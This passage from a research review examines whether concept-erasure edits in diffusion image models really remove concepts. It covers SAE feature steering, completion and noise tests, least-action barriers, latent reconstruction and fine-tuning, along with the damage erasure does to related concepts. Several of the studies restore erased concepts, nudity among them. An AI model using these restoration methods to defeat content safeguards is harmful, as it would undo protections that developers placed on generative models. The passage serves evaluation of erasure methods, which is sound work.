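| A linear probe's direction | 7% | 8% | 1% | 6% | 5% |
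| Another concept's features | 4% | 9% | 1% | 0% | 4% |
| Random features | 4% | 1% | 1% | 5% | 2% |

Adding random features or the features of another concept almost never restored the erased concept, so the direction has to be specific to the target. The linear probe's direction did little better, which suggests that a direction can separate two sets of activations well without being useful for changing the image.

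The whole contrast is the average difference between the original model's activations for the target prompts and for their counterparts, with no selection of features. For styles, it worked better than any of the sparse selections. It recovered nine of the 14 cases involving Van Gogh, Monet and Kirchner, while the weakened features recovered none. For Monet under ESD-u, the success rate was 88% with the whole contrast and 0% with the weakened features. The images again had the brushwork without the composition, but they show that the later layers of these erased models do respond to Monet's style. The attempts in the main study apparently failed because ten features per block were too few to convey it.

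Shi and colleagues also ranked features by AR instead of A(1 − R), which selects features whose contrast survives erasure. When they used the contrast ranking of blocks, adding these persisting features produced the target in 4% of images, compared with 22% for the weakened features. This seems to confirm that the weakened features matter more for producing the target.

Another possible reason is that some of the persisting features may respond to dogs rather than cats. These features distinguish cat prompts from dog prompts because they are weaker when the picture shows a cat. If the erased model draws an empty street for "cat", they will still differ between the two prompts, so they will count as persisting. Adding their contrast would push the image away from a dog without pushing it towards a cat. Comparing cat features and dog features separately would settle this.

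### Fresh scenes, human raters and FLUX

Because their main results were exploratory, Shi and colleagues ran three smaller tests. In the first, they rebuilt the cat and UCE case from public weights, fixed every setting in advance, and generated 48 images from six new types of scene. They kept all 48, including those where the original model failed to draw a convincing cat.

In the second, three people judged 20 cat images per condition. An image passed only if at least two of them each judged that it showed a recognisable cat and included the other things in the prompt, arranged as described.

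The third test used FLUX.1-schnell, a fast version of the Transformer-based FLUX. The target was "English springer", and the erasure method was Double Projections, which is closed-form.

| Model | Cats detected, new scenes | Cat images accepted by people | Springers detected, FLUX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21 of 48 | 16 of 20 | 26 of 48 |
| Erased | 0 of 48 | 1 of 20 | 6 of 48 |
| Erased, random features added | 0 of 48 | 1 of 20 | 8 of 48 |
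| Erased, selected features added | 7 of 48 | 10 of 20 | 11 of 48 |

On the new scenes, the intervention beat the random control by 14.6 percentage points, below the main study's 20-point threshold. The main study's 76% is therefore a poor guide to how often the cat comes back in general. Part of the drop comes from keeping every image, since even the original model produced a detected cat in only 21 of 48. But the intervention produced only a third as many detected cats as the original model, whereas in the main study it came much closer. The wider range of scenes may explain some of the remaining difference.

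The human judgments are more favourable. Raters recognised a cat in 12 of the 20 images with the selected features and in two of the 20 with the random ones, and the two sets did equally well on the rest of the scene. This is the best evidence that the intervention can produce a recognisable cat in the right setting, rather than just fur that a classifier labels as a cat, but it covers only one concept, one method and 20 images per condition.

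The FLUX result is weak. The selected features produced three more detected springers than the random features did. The random features slightly raised the average score above the erased model's, and the selected features raised it a further 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Effects in FLUX may well exist, but this pilot can't show that they resemble those in Stable Diffusion 1.4.

In another comparison on the 48 new cat scenes, Shi and colleagues varied only the choice of features and kept the size of the push the same.

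| How the features were chosen | Cats detected |
|---|---|
| Specific to cats and weakened, A(1 − R) | 8 of 48 |
| Specific to cats, A | 1 of 48 |
| Specific to cats and persisting, AR | 0 of 48 |
| Largest contrast | 2 of 48 |
| SAeUron's score | 21 of 48 |

SAeUron's score selects features that are much more active for the target than for other prompts, without considering what the edit weakened. Using these features restored the number of detected cats to the original model's level. At least in this case, bringing the cat back evidently doesn't require knowing which features erasure suppressed. It was more useful to know which features represent a cat well in the original model.

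### Cats from prompts that don't mention them

Shi and colleagues also tested prompts without the erased concept, applying an early version of the intervention for cats under ESD-x to 40 prompts about dogs and 40 about trucks.

| | Dog prompts: dog present | Dog prompts: cat present | Truck prompts: truck present | Truck prompts: cat present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40 | 1 | 40 | 0 |
| Erased | 32 | 2 | 40 | 0 |
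| Erased, random features added | 35 | 3 | 25 | 0 |
| Erased, cat features added | 20 | 29 | 22 | 5 |

Nearly three quarters of the dog prompts now produced a cat. The direction comes from the difference between cat prompts and dog prompts, so it makes sense that it also removed many of the dogs. Truck prompts produced only five cats, mostly in close-ups of a single large object. Random features damaged the trucks about as much.

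The dog prompts don't contain the word "cat", so the intervention must do more than repair the erased model's response to that word. The added direction is enough to specify a cat by itself. The main objection to reading SAE-Audit as a measure of what erasure leaves behind is therefore that the information about cats comes from the original model, through both the SAE's dictionary and the values that the intervention adds. Shi and colleagues accept this. They say the test measures how the erased model responds to a supplied direction, and they leave open how much information about the target the model has kept.

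Each of the three blocks receives only one vector of at most 1,280 numbers, the same at every position and step, so the vector can't contain a cat's pose or outline. The erased model has to provide those. But a text vector of 768 numbers is enough to name a cat, and the added vector works much like a new name for "cat" that enters the U-Net without passing through the edited matrices. The RECE paper likewise restored nudity in a UCE model with a computed text vector.

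Putting the missing features back should work at least sometimes for UCE, because the unedited layers should still respond to the same directions as before. The result also shows that the substitute text, which the later cross-attention layers keep supplying, isn't always strong enough to cancel the push towards a cat. The test is more informative for ESD-u, which changes the layers outside cross-attention. Its five recoveries mean that even the edited layers can still turn some supplied directions into the target.

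A more direct test of retention would take the direction from the erased model. In the matched comparison for UCE, the selected features kept roughly a tenth of their contrast or less. A researcher could multiply the remaining contrast by ten or more and see whether a cat appears. If one did, the difference between cat and dog prompts inside the erased model would be enough to produce a cat without values from the original model. SAE-Audit does not include this test. In a pilot, Shi and colleagues set the selected features to zero in the erased model without adding anything, and no cats returned, but that removes the remaining contrast instead of amplifying it.

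Another of their experiments shows how easily the original model's information can get in. In an earlier version of the method, they passed the UCE model's activations through the SAE and used the reconstructions in place of the originals, with no direction added. This alone brought cats back in 16% to 34% of the images, depending on the SAE. A faint cat signal in the erased model may have become stronger on the way through. It's also possible that the SAE, having learned its features from the original model's cats and dogs, made the activations more catlike by itself. (The main study avoids this problem by adding the direction to the erased model's own activation and leaving the rest of it in place.)

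Failures to recover a concept are also hard to interpret, because they can depend on which blocks are chosen as well as on whether the model still represents the concept. For five cases, Shi and colleagues ran the original U-Net on the erased model's latent at every step and copied its complete activations into the three chosen blocks. Cats returned in 92% of images for UCE and 89% for ESD-x, and nudity returned in 47% for ESD-x. Nudity under ESD-u and Van Gogh under ESD-x did not return at all. A short round of fine-tuning with the original model as a guide restored both, nudity in 76% of images and Van Gogh in 100%. With a different choice of three blocks, the sparse features alone restored nudity under ESD-u in 48% of images.

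### Why features are better for locating a concept than for steering it

SAE-Audit uses features both to locate a concept in the activations and to change the image. In *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) found that features work much better for locating concepts than for changing images. They studied SAE-based erasure, which multiplies a concept's features by a negative number during generation.

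They used the features only to locate the target, marking the image positions where its features were unusually active. The marked area tightened around the object as denoising advanced. They then replaced the activations at those positions with activations from unmarked positions in the same image. With SAeUron's features on a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, this removed objects about as well as steering did (85% against 87%) and left far fewer visual artifacts. An automated judge found artifacts in 57% of the images after steering, 16.3% after replacement, and 2% with no intervention. For cats, the rate was 88.2% after steering and 27.5% after replacement.

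Twenty-six raters also compared replacement with steering by SAEmnesia, another SAE-based method, and preferred replacement in 885 of the 927 judgments that expressed a preference.

Cassano and colleagues trace the artifacts to activations that the diffusion model doesn't normally produce. At a typical steering strength, 27.6% of the activation values for SAeUron fell outside their usual distribution. For an SAE on the newer SDXL-Turbo, the figure was 83.7%.

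SAE-Audit's intervention looks gentler by its own range check. On average, 0.42% of the activation's dimensions fell outside the erased model's usual range, compared with 0.22% without the intervention. Shi and colleagues warn that an activation can be abnormal even when every dimension is within its normal range. The two studies also steer in opposite directions, one to remove a concept and the other to restore it, so the artifact rates from one don't directly apply to the other. The caution about failed interventions still applies, because a feature may accurately indicate that the concept is present even if adding it ruins the picture or has no effect.

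### Comparisons without an intervention

A comparison of features before and after erasure avoids the supplied-direction objection, because nothing is added to the erased model. It also shows only what is decodable. Xiahou, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Acupuncturist*, compared edited versions of SDXL-Turbo with the original in this way, using publicly available SAEs. For prompts with and without the target, they listed the 20 most active features in each model and calculated

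score = [(1 − r_target) + r_other] / 2

where r_target is the share of the top features that stay the same for prompts with the target, and r_other is the share for prompts without it. A perfectly selective edit would replace every feature in the first list and none in the second, for a score of 1. ESD averaged 0.76 and UCE 0.57 across four concepts.

Xiahou and colleagues interpret UCE's score as a sign that it changed little, either for the target or for anything else. This doesn't follow, because the score is 0.5 whenever the two shares are equal. An edit that replaced every feature for every prompt would score 0.5, and so would one that did nothing. The most active features may also have little to do with the target, since many of them presumably represent the rest of the scene. The edits also barely worked on this model. With four denoising steps, a classifier still found the target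 in 72% of ESD's images and 68% of UCE's, so the scores mostly reflect unsuccessful erasure. The paper's own method, which uses SAE features to construct its training targets, had the highest score, 0.90. Xiahou and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison may favour such methods.

Ellement's 2025 course project at the University of Toronto, *Evaluating Machine Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, trained its SAEs on the erased models instead. He used ESD to erase "cat" from one copy of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and "Van Gogh" from another, then trained an SAE on one layer in the up blocks of each. To get a direction for "cat", he averaged the feature scores for prompts about cats and subtracted the average for prompts unrelated to animals. He did the same for other animals and for "animal" in general, then compared the directions by cosine similarity, which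 is 1 when they are identical.

| Directions compared | Before erasing "cat" | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cat and animal | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Cat and dog | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| Dog and animal | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| Lion and tiger | 0.94 | 0.97 |

The angle between the "cat" and "animal" directions shrank from about 25 degrees to 12, as one would expect if the erased model treated "cat" as some unspecified animal. Ellement sees this as a sign of successful erasure with damage to neighbouring concepts, since the directions for lions, tigers and dogs converged too. But the angle between "dog" and "animal" shrank more, from 54 degrees to 30, even though nobody had tried to erase "dog".

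The baseline weakens both conclusions. Ellement had no SAE for the original model, so the "before" figures come from the model with Van Gogh erased. He assumed that this edit had hardly affected animals. Even if that is right, the two columns rely on separately trained SAEs with different dictionaries. An SAE that happened to learn fewer distinct animal features would make the animals look more alike, regardless of the edit. The project has no "before" figure for Van Gogh. After erasure, the directions for his style and for art in general had a similarity of 0.99, but they may have been nearly as close in the original model.

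The SAEs also reconstructed the activations poorly. When Ellement passed the U-Net's activations through one of them during generation, a prompt for a dog produced scattered fur, eyes and paws. An SAE that loses the arrangement of a dog's parts could easily lose what distinguishes a dog from a cat, and the directions for all the animals would then converge. Training one SAE on the original model and applying it to both that model and the cat-erased one would show how much of the convergence comes from the edit.

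## Whether the erased model can still complete images of the concept

Most erasure edits change only how the U-Net responds to the text. If the latent already contains a partly formed cat, the convolutions and self-attention layers can develop it regardless of how the edited matrices process the word "cat". A completion test gives the erased model a partly formed image of the target and checks what the finished image shows.

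A UCE model that redirects "cat" to the empty prompt should, when given the word "cat", continue a half-formed cat much as the original model would with no text. Completing the cat is harder for an ESD model, because the word "cat" should push the latent away from a cat at every remaining step. If a cat appears anyway, the rest of the network has outweighed that push.

### Finishing a picture that the original model began

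Lu, Kriplani and colleagues tested seven methods on 13 concepts: ten objects, such as a church, a golf ball and a French horn, and the styles of Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol. In their completion test, the erased model takes over from the original after 5 or 10 of the 50 steps. The five-step version is more informative because the erased model receives less of the picture. A classifier recognised the target in the following shares of images after a five-step start:

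| Model that finished the image | Target recognised |
|---|---|
| Original | 78% |
| UCE | 43% |
| ESD-x | 38% |
| RECE | 37% |
| ESD-u | 33% |
| STEREO | 3% |
| Task vectors | 2% |
| Gradient ascent | 1% |

The methods fall into two groups that differ widely in how well they can still complete images of an erased concept. RECE is in the group that completes them better, although its extra rounds of redirection make prompts much less likely to bring a concept back. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues found this result surprising, but RECE edits only key and value matrices, so the other layers can still develop a church that has begun to form.

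The ESD-u result is more interesting because the model's weights alone couldn't show whether the edited layers had learned to divert the target's signal or had lost the ability to form the object. Its completion rate of 33%, close to that of ESD-x, suggests that it kept much of this ability. If training had destroyed the ability, the rate should have been closer to that of gradient ascent.

It is hard to say how much of each finished church came from the first five steps. Chen and colleagues' probes could outline the main object at the second of 15 steps, roughly the same point in the process, so the latent probably already fixes the object's position and rough shape. A useful control would be to run the original model for five steps with "church" and then finish the same image with the anchor's prompt. If churches appeared in 43% of those images too, redirection would be enough to explain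 the UCE result.

The low scores also have more than one possible cause, because a model that draws everything worse will complete fewer churches. The three lowest-scoring methods did the most damage to unrelated concepts, which the classifier recognised in 52% of images after gradient ascent, 53% after STEREO and 60% after task vectors, compared with 70% to 75% for the other four methods. But general damage can explain only a small part of the difference, because unrelated concepts lost at most about a third of their score, while completion of the target fell by more than nine tenths relative to the other group.

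Lu, Kriplani and colleagues also looked at what the models generate instead of the target as the edit gets stronger. With gradient ascent and task vectors, the images degrade gradually and drift towards a neighbouring concept. With ESD, they change more abruptly into varied images like those from an empty prompt. This fits their distinction between destroying a concept and steering away from it.

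### Inpainting, added noise and classifier guidance

In the inpainting test, where the researchers mask the central part of the picture, the concept came back for every method, with recognition rates from 62% after gradient ascent to 69% after UCE. This narrow range is a reason to distrust the measure, because gradient ascent and UCE differ by a factor of about 40 in the completion test.

The classifier scores the whole image, including the unmasked border, which already shows part of the concept. If a steeple remains visible above the mask, the classifier may recognise a church even when the model fills the hole with a plain wall. Scoring the same pictures with the hole left grey would show how much the border alone contributes. The researchers could also crop the image to the filled region before classifying it. Some filled regions look right by eye, including those from task-vector models,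 but a network that had learned about walls, windows and roofs from other buildings might also fill them in plausibly.

The noise test supplies no picture at all. A sampler can run deterministically, so that the starting noise settles the whole image, or it can add fresh noise at each step. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues increased the fresh noise to as much as 1.85 times the standard amount and kept the ordinary prompt. Averaged over the 13 concepts, the classifier recognised the target this often:

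| Fresh noise at each step | ESD-u | ESD-x | UCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Close to 0% | Close to 0% | Close to 0% |
| Standard amount | 14% | 21% | 18% |
| Increased amount | 28% | 31% | 22% |

The middle row is perhaps the most striking because an ordinary change of sampler brings the erased concept back in roughly one image in six, without any search for a special prompt or latent. Random noise contains no information about churches, so these churches must come from the model and its prompt. This makes the noise test better evidence of usable information than the tests that start from a picture. The further rise in the bottom row is less certain, especially for UCE, because the researchers searched over six noise levels, giving the test more chances to succeed.

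They also sketch a proof that added noise gives the erased concept a positive probability. The proof adds little because it assumes that weak traces of the concept remain, and Gaussian noise gives every region of the latent space a positive probability anyway, including regions for things the model has never learned.

The last test trains a small classifier to detect the concept in noisy latents. At each denoising step, the researchers move the latent in the direction that raises the classifier's score. This guidance revealed traces of concepts even in some models that had resisted the other tests. But the classifier was trained on examples of the concept, so it supplies information about the target. The direction that Shi and colleagues added in SAE-Audit does too.

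### How hard it is to push an erased model back to the concept

ESD and UCE look fairly similar in the completion test. Zhu (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Attacks*, found a much larger difference between them with another measure, called the least-action barrier. The idea is to leave the erased model's weights and prompt alone but add a correction u_t to its noise prediction at each step. An optimiser then looks for the smallest corrections that make the final image pass as the target:

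barrier = min ½ Σ_t ‖u_t‖² Δt, where the final image must count as the target

The barrier is zero if the model would draw a church without correction. In the ideal case, where the sampler is random and any form of correction is allowed, the barrier equals −log P, where P is the probability that the model draws the target without correction. A probability of one half gives a barrier of 0.7, and one in a million gives 13.8.

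Zhu uses CLIP to judge the final image. A stricter version also requires the image to pass a check by a second image-recognition network, DINOv2, which makes it harder for the optimiser to produce a false pass. Zhu's main comparison covers 31 erased versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4. Thirteen of them use Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), which steers generation away from unwanted content without changing any weights.

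| Method | Models | Mean barrier |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 5 | 257.6 |
| UCE | 13 | 145.9 |
| SLD | 13 | 4.2 |

Zhu concludes that fine-tuning removes the concept from the denoiser's own predictions, whereas guidance during generation leaves it there. This would be evidence against the redirection account, because if ESD only changed what the word "church" refers to, the rest of the denoiser should still be able to draw a church with a little help.

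The ranking predicts how models behave. Zhu generated 1,500 images from ordinary prompts with each of 18 combinations of concept and method, and counted how often the concept appeared with detectors that played no role in computing the barrier. A higher barrier generally went with fewer appearances (a rank correlation of −0.76). In all 18 comparisons between methods that had erased the same concept, the concept appeared less often with the higher-barrier method. Eleven of these comparisons were easy to predict because they involve SLD, which still produced nudity in 85.5% of images when the prompts were explicit, so the other seven are stronger evidence. ESD and UCE also left the match between images and unrelated prompts almost unchanged, so the high barriers don't come from broken models.

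The size of the barrier is much less meaningful than the ranking. For gas pumps erased with UCE, the stricter barrier was 286. If that were read as a probability, gas pumps would appear in about one in 10^124 images, but they appeared in 26%. Churches under UCE and nudity under ESD had almost the same barrier, about 76, yet churches appeared in 86% of images and nudity in 10%. Zhu claims only that the ranks are reliable, because the optimiser finds a workable set of corrections, not necessarily the smallest one. Running the optimiser for longer lowered the gas-pump barrier from 286 to 152.

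For three of the five ESD models, the optimiser never found an image that passed both the CLIP and DINOv2 checks, so Zhu treats the recorded barriers as underestimates. The difference between methods also remains when the concepts are more closely matched. Under the stricter version, the median is 210 for ESD and 116 for UCE, though the methods nearly tied for two artists.

A high barrier doesn't show which part of the network has changed. Zhu computes the barrier with the concept's name in the prompt and a guidance scale of 7.5, so the corrections have to overcome the edited model's response to that name, including ESD's push away from the concept. Zhu also uses the published ESD weights labelled "ESDx1", which suggests the version that edits only cross-attention. If so, the convolutions and self-attention layers are identical to the original model's, and the barrier of 258 must come from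 how cross-attention now responds to the prompt and the image.

RECE is a clearer example. Its average barrier over three objects was 277, compared with 107 for UCE, and Zhu groups it with fine-tuning as a method that removes the concept from the denoiser. But by the earlier filter argument, a RECE model is equivalent to the original U-Net with a changed text input, so its denoiser can be intact even though the barrier is high.

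Zhu also tried to repair models that still produced the erased concept. In the UCE model for nudity, the barrier was close to zero and nudity appeared in 16.2% of images. Zhu took these nude images, along with those the optimiser had found, and searched for text vectors that reproduce them. Another closed-form edit then removed the model's response to about ten of those vectors. After the edit, none of the 1,500 test images contained nudity, and the barrier rose to 245. The edit changed only the matrices through which text enters the U-Net, yet it raised the barrier to about the level of ESD's.

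Ten random directions of the same length did surprisingly well on this model, cutting nudity to 1.4%. On churches erased with RECE, random directions raised the rate slightly, from 7.1% to 8.8%, while the chosen directions reduced it to 2.1%. The ways of producing a concept that remain after erasure are therefore specific enough to find and block, at least for some concepts. Zhu also reports that the distance between the old and new key and value matrices, a much simpler measure than the barrier, predicts about as well which method still produces a concept. It predicted 18 of 19 comparisons correctly, but unlike the barrier, it requires the original weights.

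Computing the barrier with an empty prompt would distinguish the two explanations. If redirection is correct, the original and erased models should need about the same push for methods that edit only cross-attention. A much larger push for the erased model would be evidence against redirection. ESD-u would be the most informative case, since its edits lie outside cross-attention and could affect the image even without a prompt.

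The barrier also helps to explain why a model that rarely starts a church can easily complete one. Zhu switched off either the first or the second half of the corrections that the optimiser had found. Nearly all the effort was in the first half. Without it, the total fell from 173 to 5 for churches under RECE and from 84 to 2 for parachutes under UCE. With only the early corrections, the UCE model still produced the parachute every time, but the RECE model needed both halves. The completion test supplies the earliest steps, where an erased model needs the most help, so RECE can have a barrier as high as ESD's and still finish 37% of the pictures that the original model has begun.

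### What a reconstruction proves

A test can also give the model a carefully chosen starting noise, or latent, instead of a half-finished picture. In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024) took pictures of six erased concepts and worked backwards to find latents that would make the erased models regenerate them. They examined nine erasure methods, though not every method with every concept. The reconstructions were close to the originals, with an average peak signal-to-noise ratio of at least 25 decibels. (This is a logarithmic measure of pixel error, on which a drop of 10 decibels means ten times the squared error.) They could find ten or more quite different latents that regenerated the same picture.

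They conclude that erased models have not forgotten the concepts, but the existence of a starting latent that produces a picture of a church is weak evidence that the model has learned about churches. The starting latent contains 16,384 numbers, as many as the latent of the finished picture, so it has room for everything in the picture. A deterministic sampler with small enough steps is also reversible in principle, so almost any picture has a starting latent in almost any model.

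Rusanovsky and colleagues try to deal with this by requiring the latent to be a likely draw from the random noise that the model normally starts with. They measure likelihood with the formula for independent Gaussian numbers:

−log p(z) = (d/2) log 2π + ½‖z‖², with d = 16,384

A latent's likelihood depends only on ‖z‖, the length of the vector, so two latents of equal length are equally likely even if one looks like noise and the other contains a faint outline of a church. A random latent nearly always has a length within two or three units of 128. The researchers found that latents for erased concepts and latents for ordinary photographs deviate from the expected likelihood by similar amounts, with a largest ratio of 2.49, for parachutes under ESD. This rules out an enormous latent, but not the more important possibility that a latent of ordinary length already contains an outline of the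 image.

They also tested the procedure on a scrambled image. They cut one picture of a church into small patches, shuffled them, and searched for a starting latent that would make a church-erased model reproduce the shuffled image. After they put the patches of the result back in order, its CLIP similarity to "church" was only 10% below that of the original picture, but a classifier's score for "church" fell from 0.99 to about 0.0001. The model presumably never trained on shuffled churches, so it can't have reproduced the image by recalling a similar whole image.

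The reconstruction was poor, at 15 decibels, and by the formula above its starting latent had a length of about 133, compared with 126 for the intact picture. So the model reconstructs ordinary pictures more easily than jumbled ones. A single example can't show whether that advantage comes from what the model learned about churches or just from what it learned about photographs in general, such as their continuous edges and smooth surfaces. A more useful comparison would use intact pictures of objects that the original model had never learned to draw.

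In *TINA+*, Xiang and colleagues tested a U-Net with random weights, and it still reproduced recognisable targets. The network had no learned knowledge, so all the information about those targets must have come through the latents. The latents' values had shrunk far below what a noisy image should have at the same stage, so the researchers penalised this shrinkage, which suppressed the false reconstructions. With the penalty, they could still recover erased concepts without any text, in tests that covered twelve erasure methods and four kinds of erasure task.

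This is much stronger evidence than a reconstruction without such a control. But a random network is a weak control, because it has learned nothing about images of any kind. An erased model has learned about stone, windows and sky from many other pictures, and that may be enough to rebuild a church from a latent that specifies the layout. The same limitation applies to the clusters that the researchers found in the middle block.

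### Bringing a concept back by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can also test whether an erased model retains a concept. In *Erased or Dormant?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) fine-tuned models edited with UCE or ESD and report that erased concepts often returned with considerable visual fidelity after minimal training. They take this to mean that the methods suppress a concept without eliminating it.

One of the two procedures uses DreamBooth, which teaches a diffusion model a new subject from a small set of pictures. It links the subject to a rare word and trains the model to remove noise from the reference pictures when a prompt contains that word. A second loss term, computed on pictures of a broader class, keeps the model from forgetting everything else. Where the information comes from hardly matters to someone who wants to restore an erased concept, and a developer who publishes erased weights has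 to expect people to restore concepts this way.

DreamBooth is a weaker measure of what erasure left behind. People use it to add things that weren't in a model's training data, such as their own dog, so its success with an erased church doesn't require the model to have retained anything about churches. The speed of relearning would be more informative. If an erased model needed far fewer pictures or training steps than a comparable model never trained on churches, the difference would have to come from what the erased model had retained.

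The other procedure runs ESD in reverse. With "church" as the erased concept and "building" as a more general one, it trains the model's prediction for "church" towards

ε_θ(z_t, t, c_building) + γ · [ε_θ(z_t, t, c_church) − ε_θ(z_t, t, ∅)]

where γ sets how strongly to reinforce the concept. What a success means depends on which model makes the three predictions. If the original model makes them, the training simply copies its response to "church" into the erased model. If the erased model makes them, nothing comes from outside, and a returning church would show that its own remaining response to the word was enough to rebuild the concept. This is close to the missing experiment for SAE-Audit, in which a researcher would amplify what is left of the contrast between cats and dogs. It might well fail for ESD, though, because that method trains the bracketed difference to point away from the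 concept, and amplifying it would then make a church even less likely.

Researchers have also begun to look for residual concepts in video generators. Zhu describes *PROBE* (Xie, Zhang and Liu, 2026) as probing the internal representations of erased text-to-video models to diagnose what capacity they still have for the erased concept.

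## Why features shared with related concepts survive erasure

Horses and donkeys both have hooves, manes and long faces, so a diffusion model probably draws them with some of the same features. Removing every feature it uses for horses would then damage its images of donkeys too. *Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) argues that erasure always reduces image fidelity, because other prompts rely on the same weights, and that the loss is greater for closely entangled concepts. In *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) try to calculate the minimum loss before erasure, using the original model's activations.

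### Activation regions and their overlap

They record the output of one cross-attention layer in the middle block at step 25 of 50, and average it over the image positions. This gives one vector, Φ(p), for each prompt p. The activation region of "horse" contains the vectors of all prompts that produce a picture of a horse:

R_horse = {Φ(p) : the image for p shows a horse}

Separate points have no volume, so Wang and colleagues enlarge each region to include everything within a distance ρ of it. The overlap coefficient κ is the share of the enlarged horse region that the enlarged regions of other concepts also cover:

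κ = vol(R_horse ∩ R_others) / vol(R_horse)

This volume can't be computed directly, so κ is estimated from samples. For "horse", the same 50 prompts are filled in with "horse" and 13 other words. Ten name plausible relatives, such as "donkey" and "mare", and three name unrelated things, such as "cactus". Relatives whose average activation is close enough to that of "horse" count as neighbours. The estimate is the share of the 50 horse activations that have a neighbour's activation within the median distance between two horse activations. The estimates are 0.89 for dogs, 0.82 for bears, 0.81 for horses, 0.77 for cats and 0.27 for castles.

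The choice of neighbours explains part of this ranking. Mares, which are horses, alone cover 0.78 of the horse activations, while donkeys cover only 0.41. All five neighbours of "dog" (puppy, labrador, husky, beagle and retriever) are dogs. By the definition above, a beagle prompt belongs to the dog region because its picture shows a dog, so an edit that removed dogs but preserved beagles would have failed. Cats are a more informative case because four of their five neighbours (lynx, leopard, tiger and cheetah) are other animals.

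### The bound and its proof

The bound uses three more quantities. ε is the highest chance, over all prompts, that the erased model still draws the target. L is the most that this chance can change per unit of distance between activations. The damage γ is the average distance by which the edit moves the activations of prompts about other concepts. The theorem states that

γ ≥ κ(1 − ε) / L

With ε = 0.05 and the same L for both targets, the minimum damage from erasure is 0.81 × 0.95 / L, or about 0.77/L, for horses and 0.26/L for castles. The minimum is about three times as high for horses, but the actual damage from erasing either target can exceed its minimum.

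The proof starts with a prompt in the horse region. The original model draws a horse for it, and the erased model does so with probability at most ε. The probability drops by at least 1 − ε, so the activation must move by at least (1 − ε)/L. This treats the original probability as 1, although a single picture of a horse is enough to put a prompt in the region. A donkey prompt whose activation lies in the overlap must supposedly move at least as far. If a share κ of the prompts about other concepts lie there, the average movement is at least κ(1 − ε)/L.

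The last step depends on an extra assumption that seems wrong as stated. κ is a share of the horse region, but the proof requires the share of other concepts' prompts that fall in the overlap. Wang and colleagues average over all other concepts equally. In the 65-concept vocabulary they use to score images, "horse" has seven neighbours among the other 64, and they report negligible overlap with the rest. At most about 11% of the prompts could then fall in the overlap, not 81%. Averaging over neighbours alone would bring the two shares closer, but they would match only if the regions had suitable sizes.

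The proof also assumes that an edit which moves horse activations must move nearby donkey activations "by continuity". But the prompts' text differs, so an edit can affect them differently even if their activations at one layer are similar. For example, UCE can redirect "horse" while keeping the keys and values for "donkey" fixed. Such an edit may miss indirect prompts like "a jockey at the racetrack", which is why Wang and colleagues require erasure to work for every prompt. This requirement doesn't by itself imply that donkey activations must move. The theorem is best read as a precise hypothesis about why erasure degrades related concepts, and most of the support for it has to come from the experiments.

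### Thirteen methods compared

Wang and colleagues erased the five targets from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with thirteen methods. A CLIP classifier then labelled images from direct prompts, from indirect prompts that mention only typical surroundings, and from prompts naming neighbours. Preservation is the classifier's accuracy on neighbours relative to the original model. These are the averages for eleven of the methods:

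| Method | Target absent, direct prompts | Target present, indirect prompts | Neighbours preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 58.7% | 100% |
| UCE | 80.6% | 10.5% | 88.6% |
| SEOT | 82.6% | 24.5% | 85.1% |
| ESD | 80.7% | 20.9% | 80.6% |
| EDiff | 79.4% | 17.4% | 73.4% |
| AdvUnlearn | 98.5% | 9.0% | 71.5% |
| SAFREE | 91.4% | 8.4% | 64.7% |
| SAeUron (four targets) | 78.4% | 27.6% | 59.0% |
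| SLD | 99.6% | 0.5% | 58.8% |
| SalUn | 93.7% | 12.8% | 58.4% |
| RECE | 99.4% | 3.0% | 56.1% |
| STEREO | 99.8% | 3.5% | 18.0% |

SEOT and SAFREE alter the text vectors during generation, while EDiff and SalUn fine-tune the weights. The other two methods, CPE and TRUST, are meant to protect concepts besides the target. CPE removed the target from 99.6% of images and preserved 71.9% of neighbouring concepts, while TRUST removed it from 94.2% and preserved 76.4%.

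No method averaged both above 90% on removal and above 80% on preservation. But STEREO, RECE, SLD, AdvUnlearn and CPE all removed the target from at least 98% of images, and their preservation ranged from 18% to 72%. Most of STEREO's damage therefore can't be an unavoidable result of overlap. On castles, where κ is low, STEREO preserved only 32% of neighbours, whereas AdvUnlearn preserved 83% and removed the target just as completely.

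STEREO's preservation falls steadily as κ rises, from 32% for castles to 2% for dogs. ESD shows no such trend, with 83% for castles and 94% for dogs. Since the neighbours of "dog" are all dogs, ESD's 94% means the erased model still drew beagles and labradors when asked for them. That looks more like incomplete erasure than good preservation. Five other targets have the same problem, including "snake", whose neighbours are all snakes, and "tree", whose neighbours are all trees.

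Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, separate the two kinds of neighbour. When they erase "cat", they treat "kitten" as another name for the target and "tiger" as a concept to preserve. Similar but distinct objects like the tiger were recognisable in 85.0% of the original model's images, and in 64% to 66% after erasure with ESD, MACE, AdvUnlearn or Receler (another fine-tuning method). UCE kept the figure at 82.7% but left the target recognisable in 41.8% of images. Erasure therefore damages related concepts even when other names for the target are excluded. Some of this damage may be avoidable, because Amara and colleagues used the empty prompt wherever a method needed an anchor, and Bui and colleagues found that using a closely related concept as the anchor spares neighbours more.

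Existing methods can also be improved on both measures at once. CARE, a method from *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026), removed Snoopy more thoroughly than AdaVD, which edits value vectors during generation, and it changed pictures of Mickey, Pikachu and dogs less. However, when each method erased both Snoopy and Mickey, CARE removed Mickey less thoroughly than AdaVD did.

In *Erasure or Erosion?*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) found that erasing nudity similarly worsened results on prompts close to the target. One method suppressed nudity on 99.5% of test prompts and matched the original model's average score on prompts about colours, shapes and positions. But it scored 14.7% lower than the original on prompts rewritten to leave out only the nudity, such as "a man" instead of "a naked man".

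### How far the edits move activations

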